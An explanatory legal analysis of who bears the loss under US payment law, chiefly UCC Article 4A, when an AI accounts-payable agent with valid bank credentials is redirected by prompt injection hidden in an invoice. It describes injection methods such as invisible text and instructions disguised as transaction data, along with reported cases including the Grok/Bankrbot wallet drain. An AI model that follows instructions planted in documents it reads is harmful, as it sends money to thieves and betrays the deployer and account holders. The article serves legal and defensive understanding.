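# Who bears the loss when an authenticated AI agent sends a fraudulent payment

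## How an AI agent with valid credentials comes to pay a thief

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. It reads documents, operates other software and acts on what it finds. Some agents can also spend money. *Agentic payments*, an August 2025 briefing by the law firm Linklaters, uses the term in its title for transactions that agents initiate and manage for a person or an organization.

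Payment law developed around people who sign, click or telephone. When a customer disputes a payment, the first legal question is usually whether the customer approved it. That question is harder to answer when an AI agent sent the payment, because a fraudster can plant text that changes what the agent does without deceiving the customer or stealing a password. A payment that an agent sends because of such text is an injected payment. If the thief has spent the money, the loss has to fall on the account holder, the bank, the business that deployed the agent or the company that supplied it.

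### The invoice example

In an invented case, referred to here as the invoice example, a manufacturer runs an accounts-payable agent that reads incoming bills, matches them to purchase orders and pays them. The agent has its own login at the manufacturer's bank and is authorized to send wires. An invoice for $180,000 arrives in a shared mailbox, apparently from a steel vendor that the manufacturer has paid for years, and the amount matches an open order. The file also contains text, invisible to a person looking at the page, that gives new bank details for the vendor.

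The agent adopts the new details, signs in with its valid credential and orders a wire of $180,000 to the new account. The wire passes every check the bank runs, and no employee looks at it before it goes out. Some days later the real vendor asks for its money, and the manufacturer calls the bank. By then the thief has moved most of the funds. The banks recover $30,000, leaving a loss of $150,000.

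The manufacturer is both the account holder, whose account the bank debits, and the deployer, the business that gave the agent power to pay. These can be different parties. For example, if a bookkeeping firm runs an agent that pays from its clients' accounts, the firm is the deployer and each client is an account holder. In the invoice example, the manufacturer had the most information to compare. It held the invoice, the vendor's old bank details and presumably the vendor's telephone number, and one call to that number would have stopped the fraud. But an employee who only opened the invoice would have seen what looked like an ordinary bill.

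The supplier is the company that makes or sells the agent or the model it runs on (the steel company is always "the vendor"). The supplier's best chance to prevent the payment came before the invoice existed, when it could have built the agent to discard invisible text or to refuse any change of bank details that arrives inside an invoice. Whether the supplier could have seen this invoice depends on where the software runs.

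The manufacturer's bank saw much less. It received a valid credential and a payment order, which is a customer's instruction to pay a stated sum to a beneficiary, but it never received the invoice. It could perhaps have noticed that a familiar payee had a new account number, and held the wire while it checked by telephone. The thief's bank saw $180,000 arrive in an account and quickly leave again. That bank could have frozen the money, and it was the only party that knew anything about who had opened the account.

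### Prompt injection

The attacker redirected the agent through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system follows them instead of its user's wishes. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes the indirect form, in which the attacker plants the instructions in data or tools that the model uses while it works on someone else's request. This form of attack may not require the user to type anything.

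The attack works because a language model processes its instructions and its working material as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which words carry the user's authority. An agent can therefore treat text in an invoice as instructions. Blue41, a company that monitors AI agents, contrasts this mixing of instructions and data with traditional software security, which assumes a fairly clear boundary between code and data.

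Attackers often hide their instructions from people. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* lists the usual methods on web pages, including shrinking the words to a single pixel, making them almost transparent and putting them in the page's metadata. But attackers don't always need to hide them. In a test on a European bank's assistant, Blue41 wrote instructions that blended in with ordinary transaction data, and they got past the bank's filters because nothing in them looked malicious when read alone.

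Defenses help but remain incomplete. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* states that no complete technical solution exists and recommends, among other measures, requiring human confirmation for sensitive actions. Both companies sell protection against these attacks and have a reason to stress the danger, but Google sells the assistants, and Gavish likewise writes that this is not the sort of problem one "solves" and moves on from. In a dispute over the loss, a supplier can say that nobody knows how to build an agent that never fails in this way, but a deployer that gives such an agent a bank login will struggle to call the failure unforeseeable.

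### Recorded cases

The documented losses so far involve cryptocurrency. The largest clear case, on May 4, 2026, involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and Bankrbot, an agent that moves cryptocurrency in response to posts on the social network X. An attacker posted a message in Morse code and tagged Grok. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Grok decoded the message into a plain public instruction to Bankrbot, which then sent 3 billion DRB tokens out of a wallet assigned to Grok. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000.

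BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* adds two details that matter for liability. The attacker first gave the wallet a digital collectible, which helped unlock the agent's power to make transfers. Also, nobody at xAI administered the wallet; according to Bankr's founder, Grok's account on X controlled it entirely. About 80% of the funds were returned, and the rest was in dispute. The case closely resembles the invoice example because the attacker never obtained the wallet's private key, and instead planted an instruction that an agent with a real credential carried out.

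In an earlier case, players of a game paid a fee for each attempt to persuade Freysa, an AI agent launched in late 2024, to release about $50,000 in cryptocurrency. The agent had been instructed never to release the money. PYMNTS's *Social Engineering Game Exposes AI’s Achilles’ Heel, Experts Say* quotes a security executive who found the winning strategy fairly simple. The Decoder noted that the winner used only text, with no technical hacking. Freysa shows that a flat prohibition in an agent's instructions can fail, but it is little evidence about theft because the players were invited to try.

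Some losses that look like prompt injection have another cause. In early 2026, a user asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for a small sum, and it sent 52,439,283 of its own tokens instead of the intended 52,439 or so. ChainCatcher put their book value at up to $440,000. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* gives roughly $250,000, of which the recipient could reportedly sell only about $40,000. The agent's developer, Nik Pash, attributed the transfer to a chain of operational errors and ruled out prompt injection. A court would need a similar post-mortem to determine whether a fraudster or a bug caused a disputed payment.

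Attempts to trick ordinary agents are easy to find on the open web. Google and the security firm Forcepoint published separate surveys of them in April 2026, both summarized by Help Net Security. Forcepoint found one page that contained a complete PayPal transaction, with step-by-step instructions for any agent able to pay, and another that steered agents toward a donation link. Google measured a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

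Three months later Zscaler, another security firm, reported two live campaigns. One used a fake documentation page for programmers that told coding agents to buy a $3 license key by sending cryptocurrency to the attacker's wallet. Zscaler then ran its own agent against the sites with 26 language models, and four made the fraudulent payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). The test ran in a sandbox, and its result is better evidence that models differ than of how often an agent would pay in a real office. According to SC Media, the attacker's wallet had received some payments but none of the amount the page requested, so the campaign has no confirmed victim. Zscaler's Amit Banker suspected that the attackers kept the sums small to stay under the spending limits people set for agents.

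The closest case to the invoice example came to light on October 22, 2026. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes a campaign that Sublime Security detected. Senders posing as a company's chief executive or co-founder emailed its financial controller fraudulent invoices of around $88,000. Invisible text in the emails instructed any agent reading the mailbox to forward the message and its attachment to an address that looked like part of the accounts-payable process. The fraudsters still needed a person or system later in the process to release the money. When Sublime tested the message on several models, some never showed the hidden text, some repeated it in a summary and some recognized the attack. Trent mentions no loss from the campaign.

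In a controlled test inside a bank's own app, Blue41 sent a customer €0.02 and put instructions for the bank's AI assistant in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked the assistant to show recent transactions, it read the description and displayed a phishing message styled as a request from the bank to log in again. No money was stolen, and the bank has since fixed the flaw.

No injected payment is publicly known to have caused a loss on a bank payment system, whether by wire or through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries most routine US bank transfers. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a company that lost money this way might well record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud, particularly if nobody checked the file for hidden text.

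### How far agents can pay

There is little public evidence on what agents may do with real bank accounts, and it is better for shopping than for business payments. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a client alert from the American law firm Goodwin, describes agents that already book flights, renew subscriptions and buy gifts within limits the user has set, with no human review of each purchase. Visa now requires companies that offer such agents to register with its network, verify the user's instruction and keep records of each transaction.

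AI agents still seem to handle little shopping. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, says that agents account for 2.5% of searches at the department store John Lewis, up from 0.3% a year earlier. Purchases may be fewer. In September, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reported that a group of banks feared shopping agents would outpace consumer protections. In October, Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, urged customers to understand the risk of a "liability transfer". A bank may go further and refuse to let agents use its credentials at all.

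In 2025, Linklaters described automated invoice checking and payment as a possible benefit for corporate treasurers. By October 2026, the trade press was treating internal controls as a present problem. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that a company which gives one AI access to email, purchasing, accounting software and payment systems can collapse decades of financial controls into a single identity. Under those controls, one employee enters a vendor's bank details, a second approves the invoice and a third releases the payment, so a fraudster has to fool several people. In the invoice example, one agent did all three jobs, so the fraudster had to fool only that agent and did so with one piece of hidden text.

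### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who sent a payment order, while authorization is the account holder's agreement to it. In everyday banking, authentication is decent evidence of authorization because the person who holds the password is usually entitled to approve the payment.

In the invoice example, the bank correctly authenticates the manufacturer's agent, which uses the credential the bank issued to it. Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*, a blog post from a payment-security vendor, uses an old computer-security term for this kind of attack, the "confused deputy", in which an attacker with little access persuades a trusted system with more access to act for him. The permission check passes because the agent is supposed to have that permission. A stronger password or a second login code would not stop the payment, because the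 agent would supply those too.

The parties would dispute whether the manufacturer authorized the payment. The bank would argue that the manufacturer told its agent to pay invoices, and the agent paid one. The manufacturer would answer that it had agreed to pay its steel vendor, not a stranger. RUSI considers a smaller case, a microbusiness whose agent settles bills under £1,000, and points out that authority to pay existing payees at verified bank details is narrower than discretion to choose recipients. On that view, the answer depends largely on how the manufacturer set up the agent. If it let the agent update vendor records from incoming invoices, the bank's argument is stronger. If it told the agent to pay only the accounts already on file, the wire fell outside the agent's instructions.

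An injected payment differs from an older fraud, in which the thief steals the agent's credential and signs in himself. In that case, the bank's system would wrongly identify the thief as the agent, and nobody could seriously argue that the manufacturer had agreed to the payment. The bank might also notice warning signs, such as an unfamiliar device or an odd hour. An injected wire comes from the usual machine in the usual way, and may differ from a legitimate one only in its destination.

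A thief could instead deceive a clerk. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign of over a million emails that impersonated chief executives and asked accounts-payable staff to send ACH payments of nearly $50,000, each backed by a fabricated invoice and email thread. A clerk who falls for such an email acts on a false belief, but a person with power to bind the company has still looked at the request and decided to pay. When an injected instruction causes the agent to pay, nobody at the company decides to make that particular payment. The closest thing to consent is the manufacturer's general decision, perhaps months earlier, to let the agent pay bills.

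### Which US rules govern which payment

American law has no special rules for payments by AI agents. The rule that applies depends on the kind of payment and the kind of customer. The table follows Goodwin's account.

| Payment | Governing law | When the payment counts against the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Wires | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | The bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, even if the customer never authorized the order |
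| Business bank transfers, such as ACH payments to vendors | Article 4A | Same test |
| Electronic transfers from consumer accounts, other than wires | Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E | Presumed authorized if the consumer gave the agent the credentials, even if the agent exceeded its instructions |
| Consumer credit cards | Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z | Whoever initiated the payment had actual, implied or apparent authority |

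Card users can also dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that never arrived as agreed, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss.

Goodwin regards the division of loss between customers and banks as "sufficiently clear". A user who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what that party does with them, unless the bank had notice that the user had withdrawn the authority or the bank broke its own security procedures. The firm thinks the real uncertainty lies in disputes between users and the companies that provide the agents. But its examples concern agents that fill gaps in the user's own instructions badly, like one that books a connecting flight with too little time to clear customs. In the invoice example, the instruction that led to the payment came from a thief, so it is less obvious that handing over a credential determines who bears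 the loss.

The manufacturer's payment was a business wire, so it falls under Article 4A, a part of the commercial code that every state has enacted. Article 4A can make a customer responsible for a payment order the customer never approved.

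## Article 4A: when a business must bear a payment it did not approve

Under Article 4A, the bank initially bears the loss from a fraudulent payment order. If it debits a customer for an order that the customer is not responsible for, section 4A-204 requires it to refund the money with interest. The bank can avoid the refund by showing either that the customer authorized the order or that the order passed a security procedure, a method the bank and the customer have agreed on for checking that orders are genuine. An order that passes an adequate procedure is a verified order, and it binds the customer even if nobody at the business approved it. The University at Buffalo School of Law's *Bank Liability for Fraudulent Wire Transfers* cites a 2024 federal decision in New York, *Jajati v. JPMorgan Chase Bank*, for the rule that either showing is enough.

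A customer that is stuck with a verified order can still recover under section 4A-203 if it proves that the fraud came neither from the people it trusted with its payments nor through its own systems or information. A court would take the questions in roughly this order:

| Question | Section | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the customer authorize the order, or does agency law bind the customer to it? | 4A-202(a) | Customer bears the loss | Next question |
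| Had the bank and the customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure? | 4A-202(b) and (c) | Next question | Bank bears the loss |
| Did the bank act in good faith and follow both the procedure and the customer's own restrictions? | 4A-202(b) | Next question | Bank bears the loss |
| Did the bank agree to bear losses from unauthorized orders? | 4A-203(a)(1) | Bank bears the agreed share | Next question |
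| Can the customer prove that the fraud came from outside its own people, systems and information? | 4A-203(a)(2) | Bank bears the loss | Customer bears the loss |

Article 4A divides the loss between the bank and its customer and assigns none to the agent's supplier. The customer generally can't sue the bank for negligence instead, because courts treat Article 4A as the exclusive source of rights in these disputes. A customer that is careless about spotting and reporting the fraud loses the interest on its refund but not the refund itself.

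The text of Article 4A is nearly the same in every state, although New York numbers the subsections that most states letter. The drafters' official comments explain the purpose of each section, and the South Carolina Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (1995) reprints many of the original ones.

### Whether the manufacturer authorized the wire

In most wire disputes the bank does not need to prove authorization. The drafters expected verification to decide most cases, because a bank acting on an electronic message cannot know who sent it. Authorization still matters in the invoice example for two reasons. If the security procedure is inadequate, the bank can keep the money by proving that the manufacturer authorized the order. And the manufacturer can use section 4A-203 only for an order it did not authorize.

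Under Article 4A, a payment order counts as authorized if the customer approved it or "is otherwise bound by it under the law of agency". Agency law sets out when the acts of one person, the agent, bind another, the principal. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has told it to do. It has apparent authority when the principal has led an outsider, such as a bank, to believe the agent may act.

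The bank would argue that the agent had actual authority because the manufacturer gave it a login, allowed it to send wires and told it to pay bills that match purchase orders. No principal can spell out every detail, so actual authority includes implied authority to fill the gaps. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of someone who is told to send a document by overnight mail and may choose the carrier. The bank would say that the agent fills the same kind of gap when it takes a vendor's bank details from the vendor's latest bill. On this reasoning, a clerk who pays a convincing fake invoice usually has actual authority, because the clerk reasonably believes that the employer wants the bill paid.

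But implied authority covers only what the agent "reasonably understands" the task to require. A clerk who could see the invisible text redirecting $180,000 would have suspected fraud, so the manufacturer can argue that no reasonable agent would have followed it. This test is hard to apply to software, because a court would have to decide what a program reasonably understood. In Riedl and Desai's example, a human agent who spends $150 after being told to spend at most $100 owes the principal the extra $50. But an AI agent has no money of its own, so if a court finds that it exceeded its authority, the whole loss falls on the manufacturer, the bank or both.

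Apparent authority is a more promising argument for the bank. Suppose the manufacturer enrolled its agent as a user with power to send wires but told it to pay only the accounts already on file, and the bank did not know of that limit. The bank could argue that the agent appeared to have authority to pay other accounts. The drafters doubted that such arguments would often work, because a receiving bank that acts on a message on a screen does not rely on any particular person's authority. That reason is weaker when the agent has its own login, because the bank then knows which user sent the order and what powers the customer gave that user at enrollment.

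A deeper problem with both doctrines is that they assume the agent is a person. Riedl and Desai quote the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law, which defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on his behalf and the other consents. Software cannot consent, so the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent.

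Treating the agent as a tool gives both the bank and the manufacturer a reasonable argument, but it doesn't settle which of them is right. A wire sent by the manufacturer's own machine looks like the manufacturer's own act, and the manufacturer can't argue that the machine exceeded its authority, because a machine has none. If a bug in a company's accounting software doubles a payment, the company can hardly tell its bank that the software acted alone. But an outsider can also misuse a tool. If a burglar uses a company's check-signing machine to sign a check, the company has not ordinarily signed it. The dispute is then over who was using the agent when it ordered the wire. The bank would say it was the manufacturer, which had set the agent to work and had an open order for $180,000 of steel. The manufacturer would say it was the thief, who wrote the text that determined which account was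 paid.

Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook*, a law firm's guide for developers, lists another possible source of law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute on electronic records and contracts. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, every state has adopted it except New York, whose law governs many large wires. Section 9 of the statute attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comment treats the acts of a person's "electronic agent" as the person's own. The statute's definition of an electronic agent covers any program that starts a transaction without an individual's review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a binding contract even if no person looked at the terms.

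A bank could cite these provisions as evidence that American law already holds businesses to what their software does. They would have only persuasive force, because the act does not apply to a transaction to the extent that Article 4A governs it. They also don't settle the hardest question, since a court could attribute the wire to the manufacturer under section 9 only if it decided that the manufacturer, not the thief, was acting through the program. The act lets individuals undo some errors they make while dealing with someone else's program, but that protection would not help a company whose own program went wrong.

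Section 4A-206 gives the bank one more argument. When a customer sends an order through an outside communication system, the system counts as the customer's agent for transmitting it, and the terms that reach the bank bind the customer. If a messaging company garbles an account number, for example, the customer cannot blame its bank. If the supplier runs the AI agent on its own servers, the bank might argue that the AI agent is a communication system that received an order to pay the steel vendor and passed on an order to pay someone else.

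This argument is weak because the systems the drafters describe, such as the interbank messaging network SWIFT, carry orders that a customer has already written. The accounts-payable agent decides what to pay and writes the order itself. Until then, there is no instruction to pay a definite sum to anyone. If the manufacturer runs the agent on its own computers, there is also no outside system.

The manufacturer's best support is an example in the drafters' comments, in which a customer sends a genuine order and an outsider changes the beneficiary before the order reaches the bank. The drafters treat this case the same as one in which an impostor invents the whole order. The bank takes the loss unless the order passed an adequate security procedure or the customer's own conduct prevents it from objecting. The manufacturer would say that it too wanted to pay a real debt and that a thief changed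 only the destination.

The bank would answer that the order in the drafters' example was correct when it left the customer, whereas the manufacturer's own system created an order that already contained the thief's account number. That difference is real, but the drafters' reasoning depends on whether the person who made the change had authority to act for the customer, which the thief did not, rather than on where the change took place.

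A customer's conduct can make it responsible for a payment it did not authorize. According to the comments in the South Carolina Senate journal, a business that knows someone is falsely claiming to act for it, and could easily warn the other side, may lose the right to deny the claim under the doctrine of estoppel. If the manufacturer had caught its agent adopting a stranger's bank details and left the login active, the bank would have a good estoppel argument. The comments also mention *Gatoil v. Forest Hill State Bank* (1986), in which a court refused to reverse an unauthorized transfer because the transfer had paid a genuine debt and the customer had lost nothing. The bank in the invoice example can't use that decision, because the steel vendor never received its money.

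So the agent's instructions on vendor records probably decide the question. A manufacturer that let its agent take bank details from invoices would probably lose the $150,000, with no recourse under section 4A-203. A manufacturer that limited its agent to accounts already on file could well win on authorization, though the bank would still argue apparent authority. These are predictions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* reported in October 2025 that courts had not yet applied the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems, and no publicly known loss from an injected bank payment has since led a court to do so.

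A manufacturer that loses on authorization might still call the wire a mistake. Section 4A-205 covers an order that names a beneficiary the sender did not intend, if the bank and the customer had a procedure for detecting such errors. The sender need not pay if it proves that it followed the procedure and that the bank would have caught the error by following it too. The bank in the invoice example did everything it had agreed to do, so the section gives the manufacturer nothing. The outcome could change if the bank had promised to query any familiar payee with a new account number and had forgotten to do so. Even then, the bank would point out that the drafters' examples are slips, such as a mistyped account number or an order sent twice, and not frauds. (A separate rule, section 4A-207, covers orders in which the beneficiary's name and account number belong to different people.)

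### Whether the order was verified

If the manufacturer did not authorize the wire, the bank can still keep the money by showing that the order was verified. It must first identify a security procedure that the customer agreed to. Checks that a bank runs on its own initiative don't count, according to the drafters, so a fraud-scoring system that isn't in the account agreement cannot serve as the procedure. Comparing signatures isn't enough by itself either. The agent's credential would normally qualify, because the statute lists codes and similar devices as examples.

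The procedure must also be commercially reasonable. The judge decides this as a question of law, which the drafters preferred because it makes the required level of security more predictable. The New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025) gives the four factors that section 4A-202(c) tells the judge to consider:

- what the customer told the bank it wanted
- what the bank knew about the customer, including the usual size, type and frequency of its payment orders
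- which other procedures the bank offered the customer
- which procedures similar banks and customers generally use

The drafters meant the standard to be flexible. In the comments printed by the South Carolina Legislature, they accept that a customer sending many large orders may expect the most advanced protection, but that the same protection may cost too much for a customer sending a few small ones. They also expect more of a large money-center bank than of "a small country bank".

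A $180,000 wire to a steel vendor may be routine for the manufacturer, so the size of the order might not call for anything beyond a login. It matters more that a program sends the orders and no employee looks at them. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment to LD 91* (2024), which prints the revised official comments of 2022, makes clear that a bank has no duty to seek out information about its customer, but that what it does know is taken into account. A bank that issued a credential expressly for an AI agent would therefore find it harder to defend requiring a login alone than a bank that thought the login belonged to a clerk.

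The manufacturer can also argue that a security procedure is meant to protect against unauthorized orders, and that a login check does not protect against an injected payment. The bank would reply that the drafters did not want banks to be "insurers against fraud". A procedure can be reasonable without being the best available, even if a stricter one would have caught the thief. But it is unreasonable if it falls below prevailing standards of good banking practice for that bank and that customer. If the judge finds the login inadequate, and the manufacturer did not authorize the wire, the bank must refund the $150,000.

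The law deems a security procedure commercially reasonable if the customer chose it after refusing a reasonable one that the bank had offered, and expressly agreed to be bound by any order, authorized or not, that the bank accepts under the chosen procedure. Suppose the bank offered the manufacturer dual control, under which a second person must approve each wire, and the manufacturer declined because human approval would slow its agent down. If the manufacturer had also signed an acceptance of the risk, it could no longer argue that the login was inadequate. Otherwise, the judge would return to the four factors, and the refusal would still count against the manufacturer.

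An adequate procedure protects the bank only if the bank followed it. The bank must prove that it did, which is a question of fact. If the agreement required a telephone call before any wire above $100,000 and nobody at the bank made the call, the order was not verified. The bank would then bear the loss unless it could show that the manufacturer had authorized the wire.

The bank must also have obeyed any restriction the customer placed on its orders. The drafters give the example of a list of approved beneficiaries, with an instruction to reject any order that would pay anyone else. If the manufacturer had given its bank such a list, with the vendor's account number on it, the bank would have had to reject the wire or bear the loss. Telling the agent to pay only known accounts does not have the same effect, because the bank must receive the restriction in time to act on it. The list would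 also offer little protection if the agent could edit it with the credential it uses to pay.

Finally, the bank must have acted in good faith, which in Article 4A means being honest and observing "reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing". Under the revised comments, a bank can be negligent and still act in good faith, and it has no duty to investigate suspicious activity beyond what it has agreed to do. But a bank that learns of an intrusion into a customer's operations may lack good faith if it keeps accepting orders without some assurance that the customer has fixed the problem. In the invoice example, the bank did not know of any intrusion when it sent the wire. It would know after the manufacturer's call, so it would be in a much worse position if the same agent sent the thief a second wire the next day. In the Experi-Metal case, a federal court in Michigan held a bank liable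 for lack of good faith.

If the bank meets all these conditions, the wire counts as the manufacturer's order and the manufacturer bears the $150,000 loss. Goodwin's view that the law is clear is therefore generally right for verified orders. But the firm's alert does not discuss section 4A-203, under which the position of an AI agent is much less certain.

### What the 2022 amendments changed

The Uniform Law Commission and the American Law Institute, the two bodies responsible for the commercial code, began reviewing it in 2019 to address technologies including artificial intelligence. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Commercial Code Amendments (2022)* (2022) contains no special rule for payments that software decides to make, but several of its changes to Article 4A will matter in a dispute over an injected payment.

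Under the old text, a bank had to prove that it complied with "the security procedure". It now has to prove only that it met its own obligations under the procedure, which can also impose obligations on the customer under the new definition. If the agreement makes the manufacturer responsible for telephoning a vendor before paying a new account, and the agent skips the call, the bank has still complied. The manufacturer's remaining argument would be that the whole arrangement was unreasonable, since the revised comments direct courts to weigh both sides' duties when assessing a procedure.

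Under the amendments, a rule that orders must come from a known email address, IP address or telephone number is no longer a security procedure by itself, because a fraudster can fake all of these. If a business's AI agent emails payment instructions to the bank, and the bank checks only that the message came from the right address, the order cannot be a verified one. The bank then bears the loss unless it can prove that the order was authorized.

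Under the revised comments, a court judges whether a security procedure was reasonable as of the time the bank processed the order, not when the parties signed their agreement. A procedure that was adequate at signing can become inadequate as technology and banking practice change or as the bank learns more about its customer. This helps customers whose agreements predate AI agents. A manufacturer that agreed to use a password and a login code in 2021, when a clerk sent its wires, could argue that the procedure was no longer reasonable once its bank knew that an agent had replaced the clerk.

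In New York, the amendments took effect on June 3, 2026. Minnesota adopted its version in 2024, according to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*. The amended wording also appears in the Maine Legislature's *Unenforceability of certain verified payment orders* and in the same section of the codes from the Vermont Legislature and the New Hampshire General Court. *Who Pays When a Wire Transfer Is Hijacked?*, by the North Carolina law firm Ward and Smith, reports that the state recently adopted the rule on familiar addresses and numbers. On June 21, 2026, the Massachusetts General Court's website still showed the older wording. Which version applies usually depends on where the customer's bank is located, unless the account agreement chooses another state's law.

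### Whether the manufacturer can shift the loss back

Section 4A-203 gives a customer two ways to avoid the loss from an unauthorized order that the bank has verified. First, the bank can agree to bear some or all of the loss. The drafters included this option for customers unwilling to carry the risk, and it is one of the few changes to these rules that the parties can make by contract. Second, the customer can prove that the fraud did not come through its own people or systems.

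The drafters based the second route on the assumption that a thief who defeats a reasonable security procedure must know how it operates and hold the right codes or devices. They assumed the thief could get these only from a source controlled by the customer or the bank. A customer that proves they did not come from a source it controls recovers its money. The rule suits cases where a bank employee sells a customer's codes to a thief.

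The thief in the invoice example had no codes and did not defeat the security procedure, because the agent signed in correctly. The manufacturer must therefore argue its case using language written for another kind of fraud. Under the New York State Senate's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*, it must prove that no "person" in three categories caused the order "directly or indirectly": anyone entrusted with duties concerning the customer's payment orders or security procedure, anyone who gained access to the customer's transmitting facilities, and anyone who obtained, from a source the customer controls, information that helped to breach the procedure.

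The customer entrusted the agent itself with payment orders, but the agent is not a person. The commercial code defines a person as an individual, a corporation or another legal or commercial entity, and the official comment quotes the legal scholar John Chipman Gray, who described a person as "a subject of legal rights and duties". Software has no legal rights or duties, so on a literal reading of the code, an order caused by an AI agent was not caused by a person whom the customer entrusted with its payments.

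If the thief had fooled a clerk into sending the wire, the clerk would plainly be a person entrusted with payments, and the manufacturer could not recover under section 4A-203 even if a court found the payment unauthorized. On this reading, replacing the clerk with software would improve the manufacturer's position against the bank without making its payments any safer. A court might well look for a reading that avoids this odd result.

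One such reading would focus on the people behind the agent. The treasurer who gave it a login and decided what it could do is a person entrusted with payments, and the word "indirectly" might cover that decision. The supplier, as a corporation, is also a person. If it runs the agent for the manufacturer as a service, the bank could argue that the manufacturer entrusted the supplier with its payment orders and that the supplier's poor defenses indirectly caused the wire. The argument is stronger when a bookkeeping firm's agent pays from a client's account, since the client has plainly entrusted the firm with its payments.

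The manufacturer would answer that the section is about the person who committed the fraud. The drafters use that phrase in their comments, where they also call him "the culprit". A treasurer who set up the software honestly is not a culprit. This reading fits the drafters' explanation better, but the statute uses the word "caused", and a judge who gives the text priority over the comments could side with the bank.

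The bank may do better by arguing that the thief gained access to the manufacturer's transmitting facilities. The thief never signed in to anything. He sent an invoice to a mailbox that accepts invoices, and in ordinary speech a person who writes to a payments clerk does not gain access to the clerk's terminal. But he did control what the agent sent. The drafters wrote that a thief may need access "through an access device or other software", and the bank could say that the agent was such software. It would add that the section applies whether or not the customer was at fault, so the manufacturer cannot avoid the loss by showing that it protected its passwords.

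The manufacturer has a much better case on the question of information. The thief did not need a password, a code or any knowledge of the bank's procedure. He may have known that the manufacturer owed a particular vendor $180,000, since his invoice matched an open order. Even if that knowledge came from inside the company, it helped him write a convincing invoice but did not help him breach the login check.

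The manufacturer therefore has a respectable claim under the section's wording, but the section's purpose favors the bank. The drafters wanted to assign the loss to the side the fraud came through. Here the thief's instructions entered through the manufacturer's mailbox and took effect in its software, and nothing went wrong on the bank's side. A court that gives weight to purpose would probably treat injecting instructions into the agent as gaining access to the customer's facilities, and leave the $150,000 loss with the manufacturer. A court that reads "person" and "access" strictly would order a refund, even though this means a bank can follow a reasonable procedure perfectly and still pay for a failure in its customer's software.

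The manufacturer would also have to prove its account of the facts. It would need the original invoice file and the agent's logs to show that the hidden text changed the bank details, and mailbox and login records good enough to rule out an intruder or a dishonest employee. The matching amount suggests that the thief knew about the open order. If he learned about it by breaking into the manufacturer's email, the manufacturer would have to show that he did not also find a way into its payment system there.

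## Patco and Experi-Metal: banks that missed clear signs of fraud

Two American decisions dominate disputes over banks that carried out a thief's orders because the login was correct. In Patco v. People's United Bank (2012), a federal appeals court found the bank's security procedure commercially unreasonable. In Experi-Metal v. Comerica (2011), a federal trial court accepted the procedure but held that the bank had not proved its good faith. The thieves in both cases used a person's credentials rather than an injected agent, but the cases are relevant here because the dispute was over what the bank should have noticed besides the correct login.

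### Six withdrawals from Patco's account

Patco Construction was a small property developer and contractor in Sanford, Maine. It used online banking at Ocean Bank, a division of People's United Bank, mainly to pay its staff. Chief Judge Lynch's opinion in *Patco Construction Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012) describes these payments as very regular. Patco sent its payroll on Fridays, from computers in its office and from a single internet address, and the largest payroll it ever sent this way was $36,634.74.

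On May 7, 2009, someone signed in with a Patco employee's ID, password and answers to her security questions, and sent $56,594 to several people Patco had never paid. Five more withdrawals, each between about $92,000 and $116,000, brought the total to $588,851.26 by May 14. The bank's software gave every transaction a risk score from 0 to 1,000, but nobody at the bank was reading the scores. Patco's usual scores ran from 10 to 214. The first fraudulent payment scored 790 because it came from an unknown device and an unfamiliar address and was unusually large. The later scores given in the court's opinion range from 563 to 785.

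Patco learned of the fraud by mail. Some of the thieves' payments bounced because the account numbers were invalid, and the bank sent return notices to the home of one of Patco's principals. He opened the first one on the evening of May 13, and Patco called the bank the next morning. The thieves ordered another $111,963 that morning. The bank began to process the order despite Patco's call, then blocked part of the money. In all, the bank blocked or recovered $243,406.83, leaving Patco short by $345,444.43.

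### Why the bank's system was unreasonable

Ocean Bank had spent money on security. In October 2005 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which US bank regulators set common standards, issued guidance on authentication in online banking. The guidance sorted checks into three kinds: something the user knows, such as a password; something the user has, such as a card; and something the user is, such as a fingerprint. The regulators considered one kind inadequate by itself for high-risk transactions, including payments to other people. If a bank's risk assessment confirmed this, they told the bank to combine several kinds, add layers of security or use other controls suited to the risk.

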